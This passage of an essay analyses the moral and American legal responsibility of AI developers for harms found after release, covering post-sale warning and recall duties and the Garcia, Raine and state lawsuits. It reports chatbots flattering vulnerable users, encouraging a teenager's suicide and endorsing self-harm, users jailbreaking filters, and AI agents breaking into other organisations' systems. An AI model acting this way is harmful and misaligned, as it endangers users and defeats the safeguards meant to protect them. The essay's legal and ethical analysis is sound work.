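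Lange also limits what a developer may do with its findings. It may change an assistant to prevent abuse or protect children, as long as that is its actual reason and it tells users. But if it changes an assistant to fit its own idea of what is good for adults, it can wrong them even when the idea is correct. This limit is hard to reconcile with a duty to act on harms that users can't see in themselves. Lange would again have independent reviewers judge whether a change addresses such a harm or imposes the developer's idea of what is good.

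Much depends on whether a friendly design amounts to an undertaking, which many people will doubt. Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries also objected that the companies' interests conflict with their users' and that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange makes a narrower claim, which covers continuing relationships with hosted assistants, including general-purpose ones that people use for months, but not open-weight models that people run themselves. It also does not protect the victims of a fraudster who uses the model, because they were never users themselves. Any duty to them has to rest on the other grounds.

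### When a user chooses to do wrong

A user's free decision to commit fraud doesn't clear the developer of responsibility, because one person's blame needn't reduce another's. If you lend your car to a friend who is obviously drunk, your friend's guilt for the crash doesn't cancel yours. A developer might reply that the user's decision breaks the connection between the company and the fraud. This is a good argument against treating the two as equally guilty, but not for clearing the developer. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, that several parties can share responsibility without any of them being less responsible as a result, and without being equally responsible.

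A related legal defence is that someone else's later act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this defence shouldn't protect developers with weak safeguards and should be reserved for cases where the user needed a sophisticated jailbreak. That seems about right morally as well, though a sophisticated jailbreak becomes a weak excuse once the developer knows how it works and could block it.

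Many harms involve no wrongdoing by the user. For example, GPT-4o flattered people who needed disagreement, and those people hadn't broken any rules.

### The maker of a general-purpose tool

A kitchen knife manufacturer isn't held responsible for every stabbing. Wang and colleagues describe a general reluctance to hold makers of general-purpose systems liable for harm when the systems have many lawful uses, partly because makers can't foresee most uses. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) expect AI developers to use a defence from the US Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* case, which protected products with substantial lawful uses from some copyright claims.

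The comparison with a knife maker is a convincing objection to holding developers responsible for every use of a model, but a developer can still be responsible for a dangerous use it knows about. The comparison also fails for hosted models, because their developer, unlike a knife maker, can monitor how customers use the product and cut off one who misuses it. It fits open-weight models better, though a knife maker can still warn customers about a defect such as a loose handle.

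### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson wrote that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes difficult to hold any of them responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996 and later, with Cooper and colleagues, to machine learning. One group collects the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth offers it to customers. Harm may come from any of these stages or from how they interact.

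*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the result as "mutual deflection", in which each party blames the complexity of the system. The deployer says the model was faulty, and the developer says the deployer used it badly.

Harm from a released model can be hard to trace, but that doesn't mean no one is responsible. Cooper and colleagues call tracing these harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that the biggest causal contribution isn't always the one that matters most. An oil executive may have done less to cause a spill than the workers on the rig, yet still deserve much of the blame for neglecting a duty to prevent it. If people could be excused because someone else would have done the same, everyone involved could be excused.

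*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses Luciano Floridi's much broader view that everyone who causally contributed to a harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Taken literally, that would include a contractor who labelled a few hundred training examples. The paper therefore considers two conditions: whether a tool-maker could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and whether it had enough power to prevent it. A developer that hosts its model and knows about a dangerous use will usually meet both conditions, but the contractor won't.

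### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, offers a deeper objection. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they had enough control over it, and control requires knowing what the machine will do. The operator has that control when the machine works as its manual describes, and we blame the manufacturer when it doesn't. But if the machine keeps learning while in use, neither of them can predict its behaviour. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building and strands an executive on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for this, since nobody could have predicted it.

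Unlike the lift, most current language models have weights that stay fixed until someone retrains them, so a hosting developer decides when the model itself changes. The developer still can't predict each answer, but it rarely needs to. As Thompson writes of executives, it is enough that they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Statistical knowledge is often what a manufacturer needs to take precautions, though Matthias dismisses it because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee anything about a particular lift. We expect a drug company to warn of bad reactions even though it can't tell which patients will have them.

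Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Mukherjee and Chang think that a system's independence can hide human choices, so they would have courts examine how it pursues goals, what it predicts and what safeguards it has. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* questions claims that a model's harms are impossible to predict when they come from companies that confidently predict its benefits. Cooper and colleagues warn that a developer that promises its skin-cancer detector will be right 94% of the time can dismiss each mistake as expected. If accuracy then falls well below 94%, the developer can blame a bug, when the cause may be its own negligence.

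Some of the responsibility gap remains, because a careful developer may release a model, monitor it properly and still miss a harm that no reasonable company would have expected. In that case, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias notes that society already shares the costs of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Blame and repair

Someone has to prevent further harm even when nobody is to blame for the harm already done. Blame requires some past fault, whereas this responsibility depends more on who can put things right. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this idea with the example of sweatshops. She argued that people who take part in an economic system that produces unjust conditions share a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy.

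When everyone shares a responsibility, there is a risk that nobody will carry it out. Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance to watch for an organisation's defects and correct them or recommend changes. If these people fail, we know whom to blame. They should be both independent and well informed, which is hard because the people who know a company best are often its own employees.

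Thompson also doesn't want repair to replace blame. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose to concentrate on the lessons rather than blame individuals. Thompson objects that investigators have to identify individual errors to separate them from defects in the organisation. Similarly, a company's frank account of a failed update is useful, but it shouldn't replace blame if somebody ignored a warning.

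### The timeline again

In the invented timeline, the developer may deserve no blame for the release on day 0 if it tested the model carefully, but it should still have kept the means to respond. Unruh says that someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before going out, and a developer that expects some misuse has a similar reason to take precautions.

If the logs contained signs of the dangerous use from day 40, the company's responsibility for not checking them depends on who was at risk. Lange would say that the company failed its long-term users by not checking, whether or not anyone was hurt. Its responsibility to a bystander depends on whether this kind of misuse was likely enough that a competent company would have checked.

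When the company learns of the use on day 90, it is in the same position as the poisoner who has just found out what was in the jar. From then on, it also earns money from a service it knows is dangerous in this respect. It doesn't have to shut everything down immediately, but if it does nothing for thirty days, it shares the blame for the injury on day 120, even if the user acted criminally. If the injury came from a copy of the weights that someone had already downloaded, the company is to blame only for not taking steps that might still have helped, such as issuing a warning.

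Suppose instead that the company tightened a filter on day 95, and a skilled user got around it with a previously unknown method. Most of the blame belongs to the user. The company should still fix the filter on day 121, and it owes the injured person an honest account of what it knew and when.

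## What does American tort law require after a product has been released?

American tort law requires less than morality does of a developer that learns of a dangerous use after release. In most states, a manufacturer that discovers a danger after the sale may have to warn people about it, but it rarely has to take the product back. Judges developed these rules in cases about products such as tractors and power saws, which leave the manufacturer's control when they are sold. A hosted model stays under its developer's control, so the same limits on liability may not apply.

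State judges make most American tort law, and it varies by state. Lawyers look for common ground in the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, sets out the rules it believes courts follow or ought to follow. The Institute approved the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability in May 1997 and published it a year later, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. A Restatement binds no court until that court adopts it. *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that judges often treat this one almost as a statute. But New Hampshire's highest court rejected its test for design defects in 2001.

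### The duty to warn

Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm to people or property if it gave no warning after the sale and a reasonable seller would have given one. A reasonable seller would do so if all of these are true:

1. It knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. It can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume they don't know about the risk.
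3. It can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The product need not have been defective when the seller supplied it. Before a jury hears the claim, the judge must decide whether there is enough evidence on all four points.

The drafters added these conditions because the duty to warn after sale alarmed them. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors in charge of the Restatement, called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty", as Law Journal Newsletters (2003) reports. Without limits, a company that had been making machines for fifty years might have to trace every machine's owner each time it learned of a new risk.

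*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, shows how the conditions work. In July 2006, Roderick Jenks fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously injured. The manufacturer, Textron, had put its only warning about riding on the back on a dashboard label. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had written to ask for a warning on the back of the cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently told nobody else in the company. Textron also knew who owned this car, because the dealer that had bought it used to ask for new labels when the old ones wore out.

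Textron argued that people at the track already knew the danger. The judge replied that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume they knew, and Textron's own label suggested that the company thought people needed to be told. The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial and did not establish that Textron was liable. But a report of a dangerous jailbreak that got no further than an AI company's legal department could be used in much the same way as the family's letter.

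More than thirty states have adopted some version of the duty, according to *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019). Illinois rejects it, and federal courts have read Mississippi and Oklahoma law the same way, according to Bexis, a defence lawyer who blogs about drug and medical device lawsuits. So a developer that says nothing about a fault in its model could be liable in Massachusetts, which recognises the duty, but not in Illinois.

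### Why courts refuse to require recalls

Section 11 is much more favourable to sellers. A seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive, issued under a statute or regulation, specifically requires the recall, or if the seller has begun one voluntarily. Even then, the injured person must show that the seller failed to act reasonably in carrying it out. Voluntary recalls count because companies often start one to avoid an order they expect, and the drafters didn't want that to reduce their duty.

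Section 11 is an awkward rule for AI companies. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 resembled a voluntary recall. If OpenAI had carelessly left the faulty version running for some customers, section 11 might have helped them sue, but it would not have helped them if OpenAI had never begun the rollback. The nearest example of a government directive is the June 2026 order to Anthropic, but it only restricted foreigners' access, and Anthropic obeyed it.

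Courts give two main reasons for going no further than this. The first is cost. The Restatement's commentary points out that manufacturers regularly make their products safer, and would face incalculable costs if each improvement obliged them to recall older products. A Georgia appeals court added in 2009 that consumers would probably pay for recalls through higher prices. The second reason is that judges don't think they are the right people to decide. In *Patton v. Hutchinson* (1993), a case about a farm cultivator, the Kansas Supreme Court accepted that a manufacturer might have to make reasonable efforts to warn, but left anything beyond that to agencies and the legislature, which it thought were better able to weigh the costs and benefits of finding, recalling and refitting products.

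Bexis reviews decisions from many states and concludes that there is no general duty to recall. Bexis is right on the main point, which agrees with section 11. But Bexis writes for the defence, and two of the best-known decisions leave more room for a duty to recall than the blog suggests.

In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), the plaintiff argued that a manufacturer should have withdrawn its children's aspirin because a few studies had linked it to a serious illness. The California Supreme Court disagreed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the same evidence and concluded that warnings were enough until more studies were done. The court said that the FDA's view wasn't binding but deserved "serious consideration". That reasoning depends on an expert agency having already examined the danger. No American agency reviews general-purpose AI models the way the FDA reviews medicines,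 so an AI developer would usually have no such finding to cite.

In the New York case, a one-person lift tipped over in 1997 and dropped a maintenance man about twelve feet. Genie had sold the lift in 1986 with detachable stabilising legs, which had since gone missing. An expert showed the jury that a handful of switches, at $20 to $25 each, would have stopped the lift from running without its legs. The jury found that the design was defective and that Genie was also negligent after the sale. Judge Smith (2010), in *Adams v Genie Indus., Inc*, wrote for New York's highest court that the jury should never have considered the claim of negligence after the sale, because the court had never imposed a duty to recall or refit a product.

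Smith wrote that "the facts of this case" provided no justification for creating such a duty. Bexis omits that limit and quotes the opinion as finding "no justification for creating" one. Genie had learned nothing new after the sale, and the plaintiff won without such a duty because the lift had been defective from the start. A duty to recall matters much more when the seller had no reason to know of the danger at first and discovers it later, as the developer does on day 90.

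### Makers that keep control

Several courts that refuse to impose a duty to recall have made an exception for makers that still control the product. In Michigan's *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995), which Bexis counts among the refusals, the court declined to impose the duty "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship". The few decisions that require a manufacturer to improve products already in use mostly concern aircraft. Aircraft manufacturers normally keep advising customers about maintenance and repairs for years, and the possible harm is great.

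According to Crootof, even firm critics of a duty to update accept it when the danger is so exceptional that a warning won't protect people and the manufacturer can both find the owners or users and regain control of the product. A company that hosts a model already has control and can usually reach its customers, so the dispute would mainly be about whether the danger was exceptional. Many flaws wouldn't qualify. For example, a model that sometimes gets tax rules wrong isn't dangerous in the way a helicopter with a bad rotor is.

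The courts' worry about cost is also weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it without tracing buyers or shipping anything back to a factory. But withdrawal can be expensive for people who rely on the model, and judges may still doubt that they can weigh those losses against the harm. They should find a claim about a missing filter easier to judge, because it resembles the question about Genie's switches.

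Crootof writes about the reverse problem, in which a company causes harm by intervening. Some car lenders fit devices that let them disable a car remotely after a missed payment, and some cars have reportedly shut off while idling at an intersection. Crootof proposes that companies with such control should use it only when it is reasonably safe to do so. Courts would apply this standard more strictly to changes that benefit the company, and more leniently to genuine attempts to follow new regulations or protect people. The proposal is about physical devices and physical harm. If courts extended it to AI, they would treat Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 under a government order leniently, and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5 more strictly. A developer could then be liable for acting carelessly as well as for failing to act.

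Judges have few precedents and will have to reason by analogy, and Crootof shows that the duty they impose will depend heavily on the analogy they choose. A repossession agent owes almost nothing to the person whose car it takes. A utility has to give reasonable notice before it cuts someone off. A landlord has to keep shared areas reasonably safe, even from criminals, because only the landlord can put a lock on the front door. The landlord seems the best comparison for a company that hosts a model, since the company controls the place where the misuse happens. But a misused model could harm anyone, not just a known group like a landlord's tenants.

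### Is every answer a new sale?

Suppose a company sells the same ladder for three years and learns after the first year that the hinge can fail. It may owe its first-year customers only a warning. But a third-year customer can bring an ordinary claim for a defective product, because the company knew about the hinge when it sold that ladder. People with identical ladders and injuries would therefore have different claims depending on when they bought the ladder.

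Every user of a hosted model is arguably in the position of the third-year customer, because the developer runs the model afresh for each request and often charges for it. If the developer learns of a danger on day 90 and the model answers a dangerous request on day 120, the developer supplied that answer knowing of the danger. On this view, the injured person doesn't need to rely on a post-sale duty. The court would decide whether a reasonable company would have kept supplying the model unchanged, and section 11 wouldn't apply because nobody is asking for a recall.

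Peck (2022) and Sharkey (2024) come close to this view, though neither quite says that each answer is a new sale. Peck, discussing which courts should be able to hear such lawsuits, writes that a connected product "never actually leaves its maker's remote but ever-present hands". Sharkey, in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, relies on section 10 to argue that developers can't test a model before release, write up the results and then disclaim the risks that emerge once people use it.

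Courts have rarely had to decide what tort law requires of software developers after release. Contract law governed almost all software disputes for nearly fifty years, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observes that this is only now changing. Crootof cites a 2017 bankruptcy case about a software update that stopped some Jeeps from slipping into neutral but disabled part of their four-wheel drive. The court noted that the update might create an independent claim, but found the question beyond the scope of the case. Its remark gives some support for treating later changes as new conduct, but less for treating a failure to make changes that way.

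A developer could object that a subscriber buys only once, at sign-up, and merely uses the product after that. This isn't very persuasive if the company can change the model between requests. The developer has a better objection in *Ramirez*, where the plaintiff also wanted the company to stop selling something and lost. The developer would still have to explain why that decision should apply where no agency has looked at the danger.

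Courts are also reluctant to call a design defective when the only fix would fundamentally change the product. Crootof describes a 2016 case in which the plaintiffs argued that a smoke alarm with one kind of sensor should have had two. They lost because an alarm with both would have been a different product. A developer could likewise argue that a general-purpose model would become a different product if it had to refuse large areas of chemistry. An injured person would therefore do better to argue that the developer should have added a narrow filter than that it should have withdrawn the model.

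It is still unsettled whether a chatbot is a product. Mukherjee and Chang note that section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, which fits a ladder much better than an answer on a screen. If a court decides that a hosted model is a service, sections 10 and 11 don't apply. But that may not help the developer much, because a company has to take reasonable care while it provides a service, and the developer of a hosted model is still providing one on day 120. Either way, the developer can't use the tractor manufacturer's best defence, that it parted with the product years ago.

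### A duty that comes from creating the danger

American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. Section 39 of a later Restatement, on liability for physical and emotional harm, makes an exception for people who created the danger. If someone's earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, and the risk is characteristic of that conduct, they must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm. This applies even if they did nothing wrong at the time. For example, a driver whose load falls off a truck through nobody's fault can't just leave it in the road. The rule is close to Unruh's view that the innocent poisoner has to hurry back to the teapot.

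This rule could help people harmed by AI. It doesn't depend on a sale, so it could cover a model that the developer gave away, and it can require more than a warning. But physical harm means injury to a person or damage to property, so someone who lost their savings to fraud would need a different legal argument. It is also unclear which harms are characteristic of releasing a model with so many uses. Harm from bad medical advice probably qualifies if the chatbot readily gives such advice, but a burglary probably doesn't if the burglar used the chatbot only to write a letter to the victim.

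More fundamentally, a manufacturer that sells a dangerous tractor also creates a continuing risk, and section 11 would mean very little if section 39 could require the manufacturer to fix every tractor. Courts would therefore probably apply the specific rules to anything they regard as a product, and section 39 would matter mainly for models they treat as services.

### The timeline for a hosted model

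Suppose the dangerous use in the invented timeline is well-intentioned. People ask the model how to combine their medicines, and it sometimes recommends a harmful dose. The developer finds out on day 90 and does nothing, and on day 120 someone follows the advice and is hospitalized.

The developer clearly knows of the risk from day 90, and the injured person can argue that it should have known from day 40, when the first signs appeared in its logs. According to the Restatement's commentary, constant monitoring of products in use is usually too burdensome, but that is a weak excuse for a company that already keeps the logs. Sharkey would go further and require developers to keep looking for new risks, as drug companies must. Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) uses the same comparison to answer critics who think product liability can't be applied well to systems that change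 after release. But a drug company's duties come partly from federal drug regulation, and American law has nothing equivalent for chatbots.

The other conditions are easier to meet. The company has its customers' account details, and it can fairly assume that people asking about doses don't know the answers are unreliable. It can show a warning in the chat window when someone mentions a medicine, which is better than any label Textron could have used. If people reach the model through a deployer's product, the company may have to warn the deployer and rely on it to pass the warning on. The burden is small, although users will stop reading warnings if there are too many. So in a state that follows section 10, the company would find it very hard to defend thirty days without a warning. The injured person would still have to show that they would have heeded one.

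If the company had put up a clear warning on day 91, it would probably have satisfied section 10, even though the model kept recommending the same doses. Crootof worries that companies can use broad warnings to avoid liability in this way. The injured person would then have to rely on the argument about continued supply and claim that a reasonable company would have added a filter by day 120.

A warning to users does not help if the user is a criminal who knows what they are doing. A victim of that kind of misuse would have to base a claim on the company's decision to keep supplying the model, or on section 39.

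### The timeline for an open-weight model

Now suppose that the person in hospital took advice from a copy of an open-weight model that someone downloaded on day 10. The developer has no logs of how people use that copy, so the argument about day 40 fails unless there were public reports by then. From day 90, the developer does know about the risk.

The developer's main defence is that it can't identify the people who need the warning. This may be true if anyone could download the weights anonymously. A developer that required registration has a list of users, so the more careful company may have the heavier duty. Even without a list, a developer can post a notice on the download page and write to the deployers it knows about, who can add a filter. This takes little effort, and a court could reasonably expect it. Section 11 doesn't require the developer to get the copies back.

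Other people may also have modified the copy. Sharkey discusses a Supreme Court case which held that a turbine manufacturer could have a duty to warn even though others had later added the parts containing asbestos. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might similarly have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns that users are fine-tuning the model on images of child sexual abuse. This stretches the ruling considerably, because the Court was applying maritime law and limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part to work, whereas an image generator works without such training.

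The injured person's case would be much stronger if the download had happened on day 100. By then the developer knew about the danger and was still handing out new copies, like the company selling ladders in its third year. For an open-weight model, the outcome could therefore depend on the date of the download and on whether the copy came from the developer's page or from a third party.

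## What have American courts decided about harm to chatbot users?

American courts have decided little about harm to chatbot users, despite the many lawsuits. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot developer liable after a trial for a user's injury or death. The most detailed ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, only allowed a mother's claims to go forward, and the case settled before trial. OpenAI faces many more lawsuits, but the judges have so far mostly dealt with scheduling and which court should hear each case.

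### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, a chatbot app run by Character Technologies, in April 2023, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and quit basketball, and a therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. One *Game of Thrones* character asked him to stay faithful to it, and another exchanged sexual messages with him. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the first character that he could come home to it, and the character encouraged him to. He killed himself moments later.

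Nobody has proved this account in court. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then give her a remedy. In her *Order* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway mostly ruled that it would.

The defendants argued that product liability didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Courts rarely treat words and ideas as products, and they disagree about whether apps are products. A California judge had said Facebook was more like a service than a product. A Florida judge had treated the Lyft app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. Conway took the Florida judge's approach and ruled that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims concern defects in the app "rather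 than ideas or expressions within the app".

Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, users' inability to block indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and pretending to type. This line between design and expression probably won't hold, because a chatbot's stutter consists of words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design. But a chatbot's design produces everything it writes, so a lawyer could redescribe almost any complaint about an answer as a complaint about design.

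The ruling on duty may matter more, because it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product. In Florida, nobody normally has a duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia argued that control over the app was enough, but Conway found no authority for that. However, Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers when they released the app. If so, they had to reduce the risk or make sure someone took sufficient precautions. This reasoning suits post-release claims well, because the developer of a hosted model can still control the risk long after release.

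Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier lawsuits blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video games and social media, which have constitutional protection, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Another company could supply that explanation, so Payne (2025) rightly reports in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* that the defence failed "at least for now".

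Garcia also sued Google, alleging that Character.AI's underlying model originated there and that Google later supplied the computing power. Conway allowed claims that Google had made a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped to distribute it. The second claim requires actual knowledge, and ignoring warning signs isn't enough. Garcia relied on Google's own research into the dangers of its models. A company that studies its models' risks may give plaintiffs better evidence than one that doesn't, which creates an incentive not to do such research.

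Conway also ruled on several other claims:

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Allowed | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity shown to under-16s | Allowed | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted |
| Deceptive trade practices | Allowed | Characters insisted that they were real people |
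| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | It was too early to say whether access to the app was fair payment for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and it was directed at Sewell, not his mother |

The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Conway later refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Other courts may follow it but don't have to. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, though it also considers that lawsuits could instead overwhelm the AI industry.

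### Raine and the coordinated cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Their *Complaint* alleges, under both strict liability and negligence, that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. It also includes a wrongful death claim, a claim under California's unfair competition law, and claims that Adam could have brought had he lived.

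The Raines base their strict liability claim on the argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that judges who think AI benefits society will hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that he expects plaintiffs will instead have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Monitoring and safeguards concern what a company does after release.

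Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* by Batt and Dinçer (2025), who work for an organisation that represents the Raines. On 3 February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination puts similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. Proceeding number 5431 is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The judge who grouped the cases didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product, so McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read too much into the title when they treat it, in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, as further evidence that courts are willing to embrace product claims against AI companies.

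The plaintiffs broadly allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among eight of the cases. The dead were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Age checks, which were prominent in Garcia's claims, would not have protected the three adults. Their families have to argue that ChatGPT was unsafe for adults as well, or at least that OpenAI should have noticed when an adult was in danger.

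The proceeding included about two dozen suits in July 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that there could soon be 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. There appears to be no trial date yet and no ruling on whether any of the claims is sound.

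A federal court could rule first. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a lawsuit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. A separate state case concerns her death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one. He was deciding which court should act, not whether OpenAI is liable. As a result, the two courts may reach different conclusions about the chatbot's interactions with Soelberg.

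### What OpenAI knew and when it acted

Some of the Raines' most serious allegations concern conduct after release. They say OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI's position resembles the developer's from day 40 onward in the invented timeline, when signs of danger were already in its logs. The comparison is imperfect because an automatic flag doesn't mean an employee read the message. But a jury could reasonably ask why OpenAI would build such a detector and then let the conversations continue.

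The Raines also allege that OpenAI used blocking technology against requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they are right, OpenAI already had the technology for the narrow safeguard that they say was missing. OpenAI might answer that cutting off a suicidal person could make things worse, whereas refusing to reproduce a song lyric can't. That is a fair objection to blocking, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't at least have a human review flagged conversations.

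The timing of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o affects the cases differently. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update that it soon rolled back. That update can't have harmed him, so his parents have to show that earlier versions were unsafe. Zane Shamblin, who was 23, died in July, after OpenAI had publicly admitted what was wrong with the April update. His family alleges that ChatGPT responded to his final messages with praise and a farewell. They can argue that the company was on notice, though OpenAI can reply that it had already removed the faulty version.

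California doesn't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. The state's highest court has held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post describing safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. If judges decide that ChatGPT is a product and allow strict liability claims, jurors may hear more about how OpenAI changed it.

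Courts can also order a restriction without deciding who is liable. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented it from restoring access during that time.

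### Why the states are suing over safety claims

No court appears to have ruled yet on the allegations in these state lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit, sharing lawyers and long passages of text. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds. Texas also sued in October under its consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

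Consumer-protection law suits the states because it concerns what a company tells its customers. In a product liability case, a family has to show that ChatGPT is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a particular death. To prove deception, a state usually has to show only that the company made a statement likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that mattered to them. It generally doesn't have to find someone who believed the statement and was harmed by it. A private plaintiff has a harder task, even under the same kind of law. Garcia, for instance, had to allege that the deception had harmed her son.

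The states can argue, for example, that by rating its app 12+ at some times and 13+ at others, OpenAI told parents the app was suitable for children of those ages. If OpenAI knew that it wasn't, the rating could be misleading regardless of what exactly was wrong with the model or whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The states make the same argument about OpenAI's pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research, which they say it didn't keep.

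The approach also avoids a difficulty with harm that appears after release. A company may honestly believe at release that its chatbot is safe for teenagers. If its logs show otherwise 90 days later, it can't keep advertising the chatbot as safe, because each new advertisement is a new statement. The state doesn't need to settle whether each answer is a new sale or whether the company had a duty to recall the chatbot.

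Deception claims have limits, though. A company can defend a vague boast, such as calling a product trustworthy, more easily than a specific promise. It might also satisfy the law by advertising more modestly without changing the model. Penalties usually go to the state, so a victory might do little for the families.

The suits go beyond advertising. They accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking. They also cite the company's admissions about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested such agents. Bernard and Hendrix compare much of this to the states' claims against Meta, which ended in a large settlement in August 2026. That settlement may have encouraged the attorneys general, but it isn't a ruling that their legal theory is correct.

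### Section 230 and the social media cases

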